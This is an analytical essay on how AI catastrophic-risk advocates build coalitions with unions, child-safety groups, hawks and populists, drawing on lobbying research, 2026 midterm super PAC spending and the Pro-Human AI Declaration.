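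The table below gives typical views among possible allies. None of these groups is unanimous.

| Group | How dangerous is AI? | Who is to blame? | Who should act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | It could kill most people or escape human control | Frontier companies racing to build systems they can't reliably control | National governments, preferably together |
| AI ethics groups | It already causes discrimination, surveillance and exploitation; many doubt the extinction risk | Companies, and the inequalities that AI reinforces | Regulators and affected communities |
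| Unions | It threatens jobs, pay and working conditions | Employers and AI companies | Legislators, and workers through bargaining |
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots and deepfakes already harm children | Companies that release unsafe products | States, Congress and the courts |
| National-security hawks | It is most dangerous in the hands of China and other adversaries | Rival governments, and companies that sell or give them technology | The federal government, especially through export controls |
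| Populists of left and right | It threatens jobs and communities and gives a few people too much power | Technology billionaires and their political friends | Elected governments and local voters |

All six groups can agree that companies should not set their own rules. The hawks apply this most clearly to exports and military uses, while the others would extend it to much more of what the companies do. Some advocates think this agreement is enough for a lasting alliance. They argue that a few unaccountable companies are the source of both present and future harms, so people who fear different harms still need to restrain the same companies. This argument is persuasive for demands such as outside audits, but less so for rules that address only one harm, because the partners must then decide which harm comes first.

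The groups also differ in how much their beliefs conflict. A child-safety campaigner may never have thought about extinction, but believing that chatbots harm children is compatible with believing that AI could cause extinction. The same is true of many unions and populists. An AI ethics researcher who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, however, has a policy core belief that directly conflicts with the advocates'. If the framework is right, advocates will find it easier to keep partners who have no settled view of their main concern than partners who reject it.

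Shared beliefs may still not be enough if a partner's interests change. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics, 2026) describes a study by Pechmann and Hinkel that adds self-interest to the framework as "material beliefs". A union that fears AI will replace its members, for example, has a strong reason to support limits on frontier companies, but a guarantee of their jobs could weaken that reason without making the models any safer.

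### Where policy core beliefs clash

The most basic disagreement is over whether superintelligence is a real prospect. This disagreement matters little for a bill on incident reporting, since a sceptic may still want to know about accidents involving ordinary AI. It matters much more for a ban on superintelligence, because a sceptic has little reason to spend political capital on banning something they consider impossible, and may think the proposal makes the companies' products sound more impressive than they are.

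Another disagreement concerns open weights. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone run and modify the model. Catastrophic-risk advocates often oppose this for the most capable models because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Supporters see open weights as protection against control of AI by a few companies, a concern that many populists and AI ethics groups share. These supporters are numerous enough to form their own camp. *AI discourse analyzed*, which used AI to sort about 740 Twitter accounts by their views, found five clusters, including "Open Source Democratizers" and "Paradigm Skeptics". It also split safety advocates into a moderate group and a more pessimistic one. The sample consists of prominent people, so we can learn little from it about unions or churches.

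The hawks are closer to catastrophic-risk advocates on open weights than the populists are. UnHerd criticised Meta for continuing to release its models openly despite reports that China's military had used them, and criticised Nvidia for lobbying against export controls. Advocates who want to limit the spread of dangerous models can also support export controls.

But rivalry with China also produces the sharpest conflict between the two groups. UnHerd reported that Senator Ted Cruz said of killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese." Someone who reasons this way may accept a safety test that delays American companies only slightly, but will resist a pause that China does not join. Many catastrophic-risk advocates think a superintelligence that nobody can control would be a disaster whoever built it, so they would seek an agreement with China. The two groups can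 campaign together for chip controls but oppose each other over a treaty.

Populists also disagree among themselves. The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* describes a conservative populist coalition that wants to protect jobs and rebuild American manufacturing. Left-wing populists share the concern about jobs, but the two sides usually disagree about the size of the state, which is a deep core belief. A catastrophic-risk group that allies with both may find that they want different regulators, or that one side wants no new regulator.

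### Studies of AI policy

*The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, by Müller-Perron and a co-author, applies the framework directly to AI. It identifies two competing coalitions under President Biden. "Innovation regulationists" wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The study uses the two sides' beliefs, resources and strategies to explain why the United States hesitated to adopt comprehensive rules.

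This two-way division is much simpler than Gage's map of six factions, but the two may suit different questions. When legislators are deciding whether to regulate at all, most groups can take one of two sides. The finer divisions matter when supporters of regulation have to write the rules.

Evidence from Europe also suggests that there are more than two sets of views. Bakiner (2023), whose work Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise, analysed 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act. Each kind of organisation described the problems of AI differently, often in conflicting ways, and they disagreed with lawmakers about how the law should oversee AI. The study did not test the framework, and written responses don't show who worked together privately.

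### Alliances of convenience

Groups with opposed beliefs sometimes win together, as the opponents of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws did. Opposition to data centres has brought together a similar mix. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) reported that both progressives and Trump supporters were fighting local projects because of their effects on the environment and energy prices. In November 2026, according to Gage, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Given these wins, advocates might reasonably ask why they should worry about policy core beliefs at all.

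There is limited evidence that these coalitions are short-lived. Defenders of the framework can argue that they are coalitions of convenience, which last only as long as the fight that created them, and Ingold and colleagues say researchers expect such coalitions in new policy fields. But they surveyed each field only once, so they couldn't observe how long partnerships lasted. Kammerer and Ingold followed partnerships over time, but their main estimate doesn't separate forming a partnership from keeping one.

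A short alliance may be enough to defeat one bill. But preemption was back in a House draft within a year of the moratorium's defeat, so its opponents had to organise again. A law that creates a regulator would require even longer cooperation.

Partners can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2021 paper by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed such "incompletely theorized agreements" between people concerned with AI's near-term and long-term effects, on subjects such as military AI and the protection of public debate from AI-generated deception. The signers of the September 2026 letter to the Senate could similarly support independent audits without deciding whether extinction or harm to children was the greater concern. Such an agreement is most secure when the demand is precise, because the partners' reasons will matter again if they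 later have to decide what the auditors should look for first.

Working together may eventually bring partners' beliefs closer. Kammerer and Ingold found that organisations moved towards the views of other organisations their partners already agreed with, but found no sign that working together directly made two partners' beliefs more alike. Catastrophic-risk advocates might persuade a union this way, especially if some of the union's existing allies already took the danger seriously. But advocates who spend years among people worried about jobs may themselves come to see AI mainly as a jobs issue.

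## What diverse allies add in political power

An ally that disagrees with catastrophic-risk advocates about much else may still be worth having if it can persuade legislators whom the advocates can't. It can contribute money, expertise, members who vote, access to other legislators, and information about how many constituents care. Political scientists who have studied the effects of such contributions in Congress, federal agencies and several European countries have found more consistent benefits from the variety of supporters than from their number.

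### What an ally can contribute

More than anything else, the advocates lack members. A national union or church has people in many congressional districts who can call their representative, attend a public meeting and vote. But a membership figure can overstate an ally's influence. When a union with a million members signs a letter about AI audits, legislators know that those members won't necessarily base their votes on the issue.

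Money seems to buy less influence over legislation than people often assume. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, examined all federal energy legislation in the 2007–08 Congress. Companies' lobbying spending had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law, yet the average return on that spending was over 130 per cent. Such a small effect can be profitable because some policies are worth so much to a company. If a policy is worth $1 billion, raising its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 million. But a change that small is little help to an advocacy group that needs one particular law.

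Diverse allies can also give a coalition access to more legislators. Groups give the highest priority to lobbying committee members who already agree with them, according to *Organized Interests and the Decision of Whom to Lobby in Congress* (Hojnacki and Kimball, 2014), and those members may then lobby their colleagues. A church network that a conservative committee member trusts could therefore get an AI bill a hearing that a safety nonprofit couldn't.

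The last two contributions are both kinds of information. *List of Key Terms*, a glossary for research on public pressure campaigns, distinguishes technical from political information and credits the distinction to Nelson and Yackee (2012). On an AI bill, technical information might include how an auditor can test a model for dangerous abilities, and political information might include which voters would be angry if the bill failed. Catastrophic-risk advocates can already supply much of the technical information, but unions, churches and parents' groups are better placed to supply political information.

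Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book about American social policy, explains why diverse allies might persuade legislators more than the same number of similar ones. Diverse allies have different contacts and tactics, and their agreement suggests that a proposal appeals to more than one interest. Their alliances are also hard to keep together, so legislators can infer that the members care about the proposal.

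### Size and diversity in Congress

Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60 per cent of lobbying campaigns did not change policy, partly because existing law has a built-in advantage. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

This doesn't make resources useless, since lobbyists rarely work alone and a poor group may have rich allies. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) found that policymakers respond to the overall structure of a conflict, not to the resources of individual groups. Support from government officials also seems to help. But in a review of the 2009 book, Yackee (2010) asked whether such support is a resource, since much of lobbying is trying to win officials over. Yackee also doubted that the results show a strong bias towards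 existing law, because policy changed on 40 per cent of the issues within four years.

In *Prioritized Interests*, a dissertation that became a 2020 article in the Journal of Politics, Geoffrey Lorenz (2017) separated size from diversity more directly. Lorenz analysed 4,757 bills from 2005 to 2014 on which interest groups had taken public positions, to see whether a committee marked up each bill (debated and amended it) or reported it to the full chamber. Lorenz measured diversity by counting the different industries and causes among a bill's supporters and subtracting the number among its opponents. Ten oil companies would count as one interest, while an oil company, a union and a church would count as three.

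Lorenz compared bills one standard deviation below the average with bills one standard deviation above it, holding other factors at their averages:

| Supporters' advantage over opponents | Size of the gap compared | Change in the chance of committee attention |
|---|---|---|
| Different industries and causes | About 18 | Up about 9 percentage points |
| Number of organisations | About 43 | Down about 11 percentage points |
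| Contributions from political action committees | About $77 million | No reliable change |

The 2020 article reports little association with size, so the negative figure may not be robust. In either version, numbers alone did not help.

By these estimates, if a bill already has more supporters than opponents, adding an organisation from an industry or cause already on its side would lower its odds of committee attention by roughly 1 per cent, while adding one from a new industry or cause would raise them by roughly 2 per cent. One ally makes little difference, but 20 from different new industries or causes would raise a bill's chance of committee attention from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent. On this measure, 20 AI safety nonprofits would probably add less than the 20 organisations that signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate, which included consumer, child-safety and conservative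 family groups.

Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have limited time and prefer bills that can survive later votes, and varied support suggests that a bill can. Lorenz presents the research in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, which gives two Republican bills from 2017 as examples. The bill to replace the Affordable Care Act failed, and its opponents represented a much wider range of interests than its supporters did. The tax bill passed even though more organisations opposed it than supported it. Lorenz suggests this was because its supporters were more diverse.

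The association was stronger when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, as they will from January 2027. It was also stronger for bills sponsored by members of the majority party. Minority-party bills showed no clear benefit overall, so a diverse coalition can't make up for having a sponsor from the minority party.

Getting a committee's attention doesn't make a bill law, and the evidence on final passage is more favourable to large coalitions, at least in California. Among more than 33,000 state bills from 1997 to 2018, those with more supporters or more varied supporters passed the legislature more often. But extra supporters helped less when a coalition was already diverse. Among coalitions whose members had often taken the same side before, diversity seemed to matter more than size.

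### Diversity in federal agencies

A law that requires audits of frontier models would leave many details to an agency. The agency would publish a draft rule, invite comments and then issue a final rule with the force of law. Coalitions that win in Congress can therefore lose much of what they won if they don't take part in rulemaking.

Nelson and Yackee found that coalitions influenced federal rules when their members agreed on a position and some of them could supply technical information. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied a later stage, when the president's Office of Management and Budget reviews rules. Across more than 1,500 regulations, lobbying was associated with changes to the rules' text.

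Maraam Dwidar tested the effect of coalition diversity on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a coalition's comment shared with the final rule. Quotations from the proposed rules could have inflated the overlap, so Dwidar removed them by hand from about 225 comments, and the results barely changed. The method still can't show that an agency copied a phrase because of who signed the comment.

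Dwidar's measure separates organisational diversity from partisan diversity, which people often confuse. In Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar gives Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as an example of organisational diversity. The ACLU working with the National Rifle Association would be partisan diversity. Agencies adopted more language from organisationally diverse coalitions but not from bipartisan ones. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) also found that larger and richer coalitions had more influence, so size may matter more in agencies than in congressional committees.

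A companion study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021), examined groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. It found that organisational diversity and money predicted influence on behalf of the groups' most disadvantaged members, but working in a coalition did not by itself. Like catastrophic-risk advocates, these groups have fewer resources than their opponents, but unlike those advocates, they have constituents who can describe the harm from experience.

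Dwidar's results suggest that an agency would be less interested in an alliance's partisan range, even one from Elizabeth Warren to Steve Bannon, than in whether it also included, say, engineers, insurers and hospital workers. Partisan range is still useful for reaching 60 votes in the Senate, but it may be getting harder to achieve because American interest groups are increasingly forming coalitions within one party. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson describes groups taking positions outside their own fields to support their party's other allies, though coalitions across parties have historically worked better.

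### When a narrow coalition does better

Whether diverse allies help a coalition can depend on how many organisations are lobbying on the issue. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were significantly more likely than coalitions of similar groups to get what they wanted when many organisations were lobbying on an issue, but did worse when few were.

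Junk reasons that policymakers worry more about backlash on a crowded issue, so broad support reassures them. Competition also gives the partners a reason to put up with one another. On a quiet issue, the coalition has just as much trouble agreeing on a position but gains less from doing so.

Dwidar found that coalitions in general had more influence when a rule attracted little attention. This is compatible with Junk's findings, which compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones. When an issue gets little attention, any coalition may find it easier to influence, and narrow coalitions may still have an advantage over diverse ones.

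For AI policy, this suggests using different coalitions for different tasks. A federal licensing law would draw companies, unions, states and both parties into the fight, the conditions under which Junk found that breadth helps. A standard for how auditors record test results might attract a dozen specialists, and a few technically skilled groups could probably handle it better than a wider alliance. The evidence comes from European policymaking, though, where parties and lobbying work differently than in the United States.

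### Did the allies cause the success?

None of these researchers could assign allies to bills at random. Groups may prefer to support bills that are already likely to succeed, which would make their backing look more effective than it was. Popular or harmless bills may also attract varied supporters and pass easily for the same reason.

Earlier research found that more groups lobby on a bill as it advances, so Lorenz's model accounts for the total number of groups involved. Lorenz also argues that late arrivals would distort the result only if they regularly came from new industries or causes and supported the bill, and knows of no evidence that they do. Both points make reverse causation less likely, but they don't rule it out. The data also overrepresent prominent bills, and prominence is one of the conditions under which Junk found diversity helpful.

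A more serious problem for advocates is that a bill may advance because its sponsors weakened it to attract allies. In Lorenz's study, a strict audit bill and a weakened one would count as equal successes if both got out of committee. Advocates can therefore use the study to help judge a bill's chance of advancing, but not how much of the original bill will be left.

The quality of the partnership probably matters too. Dwidar also wrote a book based on seven years of research into more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice. Dwidar writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* that the successful coalitions combined members of different backgrounds and specialities with structures that helped them learn and adapt. Signing a joint letter does not by itself create such structures, however varied the signatories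 are.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The November 2026 elections were the first general-election test of AI campaign money. By November 6, AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. The industry had more in reserve. Its main network, Leading the Future, said in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

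| Network | Main sources of money | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Lost the three competitive races it chose; most of its wins were in safe seats |
| Public First (safety) | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and some of its researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
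| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (populist) | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

Anthropic's $40 million gift to the safety network lets critics describe safety money as industry money too.

Public First tried to build support in both parties, with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The Democrats it backed who won included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 as a California state senator. Of the Republicans Gage names, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The populist groups had the simpler aim of making AI money a political liability by defeating candidates they associated with it.

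These results are hard to interpret because 2026 was a wave year, in which Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Outside Leading the Future's safe seats, Gage names 13 candidates whom the industry and safety networks backed. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the industry network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety network supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as one would expect if party mattered more than AI money.

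The populists' perfect record has the same weakness. Their 11 targets were ten people, because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, whose defeats could be explained by a Democratic wave. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat can't be explained that way. Estimating the effect of the populists' money would require comparing the targeted Republicans with similar Republicans whom nobody targeted, to see whether the targeted ones lost by more.

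Primary elections had earlier given the opposite impression, but the two networks' high success rates may show only that they are good at predicting results. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and Public First's candidates had won 10 of its 11 races, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Political groups often back likely winners, and both networks could hardly have been that persuasive.

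The votes on data centres are better evidence of what an unusual alliance with a broad membership but a narrow agenda can do. The 41 local measures were in ten states, with nearly 20 in Ohio, and opponents of data centres lost only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters chose between positions on a project, not between parties, so the Democratic wave probably explains less of the result.

Even so, measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already well organised. Residents who reject a data centre because of electricity prices may have no view on audits of frontier models. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. As late as July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found no clear sign that candidates were winning or losing on AI alone.

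### New York's 12th district and counterspending

The two large networks had already opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had written one of the first state AI safety laws, according to NOTUS. Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores and Public First spent money to help him, and he lost to Micah Lasher. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the only race until then in which both sides had competed over the same seat, and that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

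Leicht uses the race to argue that concentrated money draws counterspending. The industry's network wants to convince politicians that supporting regulation is dangerous, while the safety network wants to convince them that they can survive it. When one network endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to oppose that candidate, and both end up spending on the same race. Opponents don't need to match every dollar, because a much smaller sum can turn the spending into a scandal. Lasher had been the favourite from the start, and Leicht points out that even $19 million was not enough to elect Bores.

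Leicht thinks the wider damage is that politicians avoid the subject of AI. Congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on it, and some candidates have stopped discussing it. Leicht therefore wants AI safety funding spread across many organisations with different politics, so that opponents have no single target. For example, a national-security group could approach hawkish Republicans while a separate group worked with left-wing populists. This would give advocates diverse allies without uniting them in one coalition.

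The primary fits Leicht's account but can't establish all of it, because it was a single race with a strong favourite, and Lasher might have won if neither network had spent anything. The result in Utah also suggests that not every politician is intimidated. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose AI bill died after White House pressure, attacked AI super PAC money and won a state Senate race.

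Leicht concedes that Public First's strategists could defend the New York campaign as deterrence, even if it provoked a response. If they had left Bores undefended, Leading the Future might have gained a reputation for ending the careers of politicians it disliked. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, gained that reputation after spending about $200 million on the 2024 elections. Leicht replies that as voters come to care more about AI, a position's popularity will matter more than the money behind it. If that is right, allies with members of their own should become more valuable relative to donors, because AI companies can match an advertising campaign more easily than they can find teachers and parents in a legislator's district to support them.

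## Whether breadth answers the charge of elitism

Allies with members of their own may also help answer the criticism, made on both the left and the right, that AI safety is a project of the rich and well connected. More money would only make that criticism worse. The critics don't all mean the same thing, though, and a broad coalition answers some versions of the charge well and others hardly at all.

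### What the critics allege

Some critics object to the kind of people working to reduce AI risk. One is Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she described effective altruists as an overwhelmingly white and male group, based mostly in Oxford and Silicon Valley, whose ideology was driving the AI research agenda. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a more sympathetic history by Campos and Schiff, also calls the field an "elite-led project" and contrasts it with the mass movements on climate change and animal welfare.

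Others see a conflict of interest. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that the Center for AI Safety started, so this complaint circulates among the advocates too.

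In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is that a company worth a trillion dollars could easily afford an audit that might ruin a start-up.

Matthew Petti made a related argument in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026. Petti thinks the companies and the people who warn of extinction share a worldview in which superintelligence will soon supplant humanity. He concludes that their rules would leave AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly" and deprive the public of the technology it needs to defend itself.

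No coalition could satisfy all these critics, because Williams fears that the advocates are too compromised to stop the companies, while Petti fears that the advocates will stop too much research.

### The money and the staff

Some facts support the critics. According to Campos and Schiff, a small group of private donors first funded work on extreme AI risks. The investor Peter Thiel was the lead donor to MIRI, one of the earliest organisations to warn about artificial general intelligence. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated aim of building such a system, and Thiel became its first investor.

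Donors later paid for expertise in government. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) drew attention to a Politico investigation of "a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers" in Washington. Politico found that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies.

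Anthropic is the critics' main example today. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them from effective altruism. Some of those employees became extremely rich when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Torres (2026) had predicted in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the sale would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. If that happens, any law that lowered Anthropic's value would reduce the income of safety groups that depend on gifts of its shares.

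But the advocates and the companies have also clashed publicly. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". The evidence that the advocates and the companies share origins and financial ties is much stronger than the evidence that they want the same laws.

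### Why an unexpected endorsement counts

A legislator who has heard all this may discount anything a safety group says but might still listen to somebody else. The political scientist Randall Calvert gave a reason for this in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). He argued that a decision-maker can gain more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one, because advice that goes against the adviser's bias is strong evidence.

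Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI bill is sound. A safety nonprofit likes nearly every AI bill, so it would endorse 95 per cent of sound ones and 80 per cent of unsound ones. A conservative family group dislikes federal regulation, and would endorse 40 per cent of sound bills and 5 per cent of unsound ones. If the family group endorses this bill, the chance that the bill is sound becomes

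(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155,

or about 77 per cent. The table gives the other results.

| Group | Chance the bill is sound if the group endorses it | Chance the bill is sound if the group refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofit | 34% | 10% |
| Conservative family group | 77% | 21% |

The nonprofit's support barely helps to answer the charge of elitism, and support from ten more nonprofits with the same outlook would add little, but the group's refusal would be strong evidence for the charge.

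Endorsements from several unlikely supporters can be stronger evidence than one, but only if the supporters reached their conclusions separately. A second family group with the same habits, deciding separately, would raise the figure from 77 per cent to about 96 per cent. If it copied the first group, the figure would stay at 77 per cent.

Besides evidence, allies can offer representation. A teachers' union has a claim to speak for teachers because its members can replace its president, whereas nobody elects the director of a think tank. But the members probably didn't choose their president for her views on superintelligence.

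### The signatures on the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the most ambitious attempt so far to gather support of this kind, and lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. Besides Bannon, they include President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals.

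By Calvert's reasoning, the most informative signatures do not always come from the most famous people. Bannon had already fought the moratorium on state AI laws and signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, so few legislators can have been surprised when he signed again. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, is a more interesting case, because in 2023 she had criticised talk of existential risk as a distraction from harms that AI was already causing.

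However, it is hard to tell which of the text's 33 principles Whittaker's signature supports. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible could sign because of the ones on privacy and monopolies. In the example above, suppose that adding such principles makes the family group more likely to sign whether or not the safety rules are sound, so that it signs 60 per cent of the time if they are and 35 per cent if they are not. Its signature then raises the legislator's estimate to only about 42 per cent, instead of 77. A broad agenda can attract more unlikely allies, but each signature is weaker evidence for any one demand. The 30-word statement of October 2025 did not have this problem.

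The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an important signatory from the American union movement, made its reservations public in a statement published alongside the declaration. It supported "the spirit" of the principles and affirmed the five headings, but did not mention the prohibition on superintelligence. It also added eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and a voice for workers in AI research. The Future of Life Institute had at first listed the whole AFL-CIO as a signatory, and The Verge had to correct its report.

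The declaration also contains principles against AI monopolies, bailouts and regulatory capture. These may reassure someone who shares Sacks's suspicions, but they don't answer Petti's criticism. Whether an audit rule protects large companies depends on its cost, its exemptions and who enforces it, not on how many people signed the declaration.

### Who convened the coalition

The Future of Life Institute began the project. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, invited the participants to a private meeting in a New Orleans hotel. They did not know who else was coming until they walked in. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, had seen companies dominate similar gatherings through their size and funding.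 This was a sensible choice for a coalition that wanted to answer the charge of industry capture.

*Keep The Future Human* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting, dates it to January 26–28 and lists 100 people. They include staff of the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and the founders of parents' groups. Twelve worked for the Future of Life Institute and another eight came from MIRI, the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI US and ARI, so at least a fifth of those listed belonged to organisations already active on AI safety. Only one, from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, worked for a labour organisation.

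The institute also wrote the preamble, and the published declaration uses the same wording. The partners had more say over the principles, which took several workshops to write. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that she had helped draft the document, though she missed the New Orleans meeting. At least 94 per cent of those present approved each position.

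That figure may mean that the participants discovered how much they agreed, as several said afterwards. But the institute chose whom to invite, and guests who were already fed up with the technology companies were likely to agree with each other. A vote in which the partners rejected something the institute wanted would be better evidence that they shared control.

Hardin also announced an advertising campaign, paid for by the institute, of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Much of the institute's wealth comes from one gift of cryptocurrency tokens, worth about $665 million when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, donated them in 2021. A critic who dislikes the influence of rich donors could object to Buterin too, though he does not profit from frontier AI rules in the way that Sacks suspects Anthropic would.

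### From a declaration to a standing coalition

In September 2026 some of the same people created a permanent body. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced members from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported that Sanders, Bannon and Coxon would appear together at a "pro-human" AI event on the same day.

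The leadership is much less varied than those three speakers. The Pro-Human AI Coalition names five co-founders: its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann; its executive director, Lara Galinsky; Frank McCourt of Project Liberty; Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute; and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. McCourt is a billionaire. Five organisations form the steering committee:

- Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec
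- Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam established
- Ergo Impact
- the Future of Life Institute
- Project Liberty

The list includes no union, church or parents' group. The coalition may still do useful work, since it plans to coordinate policy across states and countries and design safer AI systems, among other things. But someone who says that a few wealthy donors run AI safety would not be persuaded by the list. The declaration is a better answer to that charge because its signatories include organisations with large memberships, although signing gives them no power over what happens next.

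### Manufactured support

Organising the public can also create a new version of the charge, because the supporters themselves can look like the donors' creation. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argued that a movement built by safety funders would damage existing support. Leicht says the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium on state AI laws believed the opposition to it was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous months organising right-wing populists, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as paid for. Leicht adds that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch the field's funding and discount advice they can trace to its main donors.

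The reasoning resembles Calvert's. Legislators care about 5,000 angry callers because the calls suggest that many more voters feel the same. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that voters are seriously worried about AI. If half of all worried districts would produce that many calls, but only 5 per cent of unworried ones would, the calls raise that chance to 81 per cent. Now suppose a well-funded campaign can produce the same number of calls in 70 per cent of worried districts and 40 per cent of unworried ones. The chance rises only to 43 per cent, and people who would have called anyway lose influence too.

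Recent campaigns make this worry reasonable. Ekō, a campaigning organisation whose director attended the New Orleans meeting, runs a petition for the declaration. According to *Pro Human Declaration*, one version of the petition page, the people who wrote the declaration asked for help finding a million supporters. The page covers surveillance, addicted children and propaganda, so many people may sign without thinking about catastrophic risk. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is clearer that its signers want a global slowdown through international agreements. However, popular video creators recruit the signers and the Center for AI Safety delivers their names to lawmakers, which is the kind of connection an opponent would publicise.

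Organised support can be sincere. Unions and churches also pay staff to persuade people to call Congress, and the callers usually mean what they say. Joe Allen of Humans First, who took part in the New Orleans meeting, told Nguyen that nobody could "engineer" a pro-human movement, only inspire one. Leicht is also predicting how legislators will react, and doesn't name any of the officials who supposedly discount the advice. The argument would be stronger if legislators had ignored the public after the advertising and petitions of 2026 began.

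### What the polls can settle

Advocates can reply that pollsters can measure public opinion, so nobody needs to guess it from telephone calls. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gives further results from the survey in which a majority of likely voters wanted to prohibit superintelligence. Asked to choose between opposing statements, 80 per cent wanted humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI, and the rest were unsure. Javorsky said the poll tested whether the principles appealed to people outside the room.

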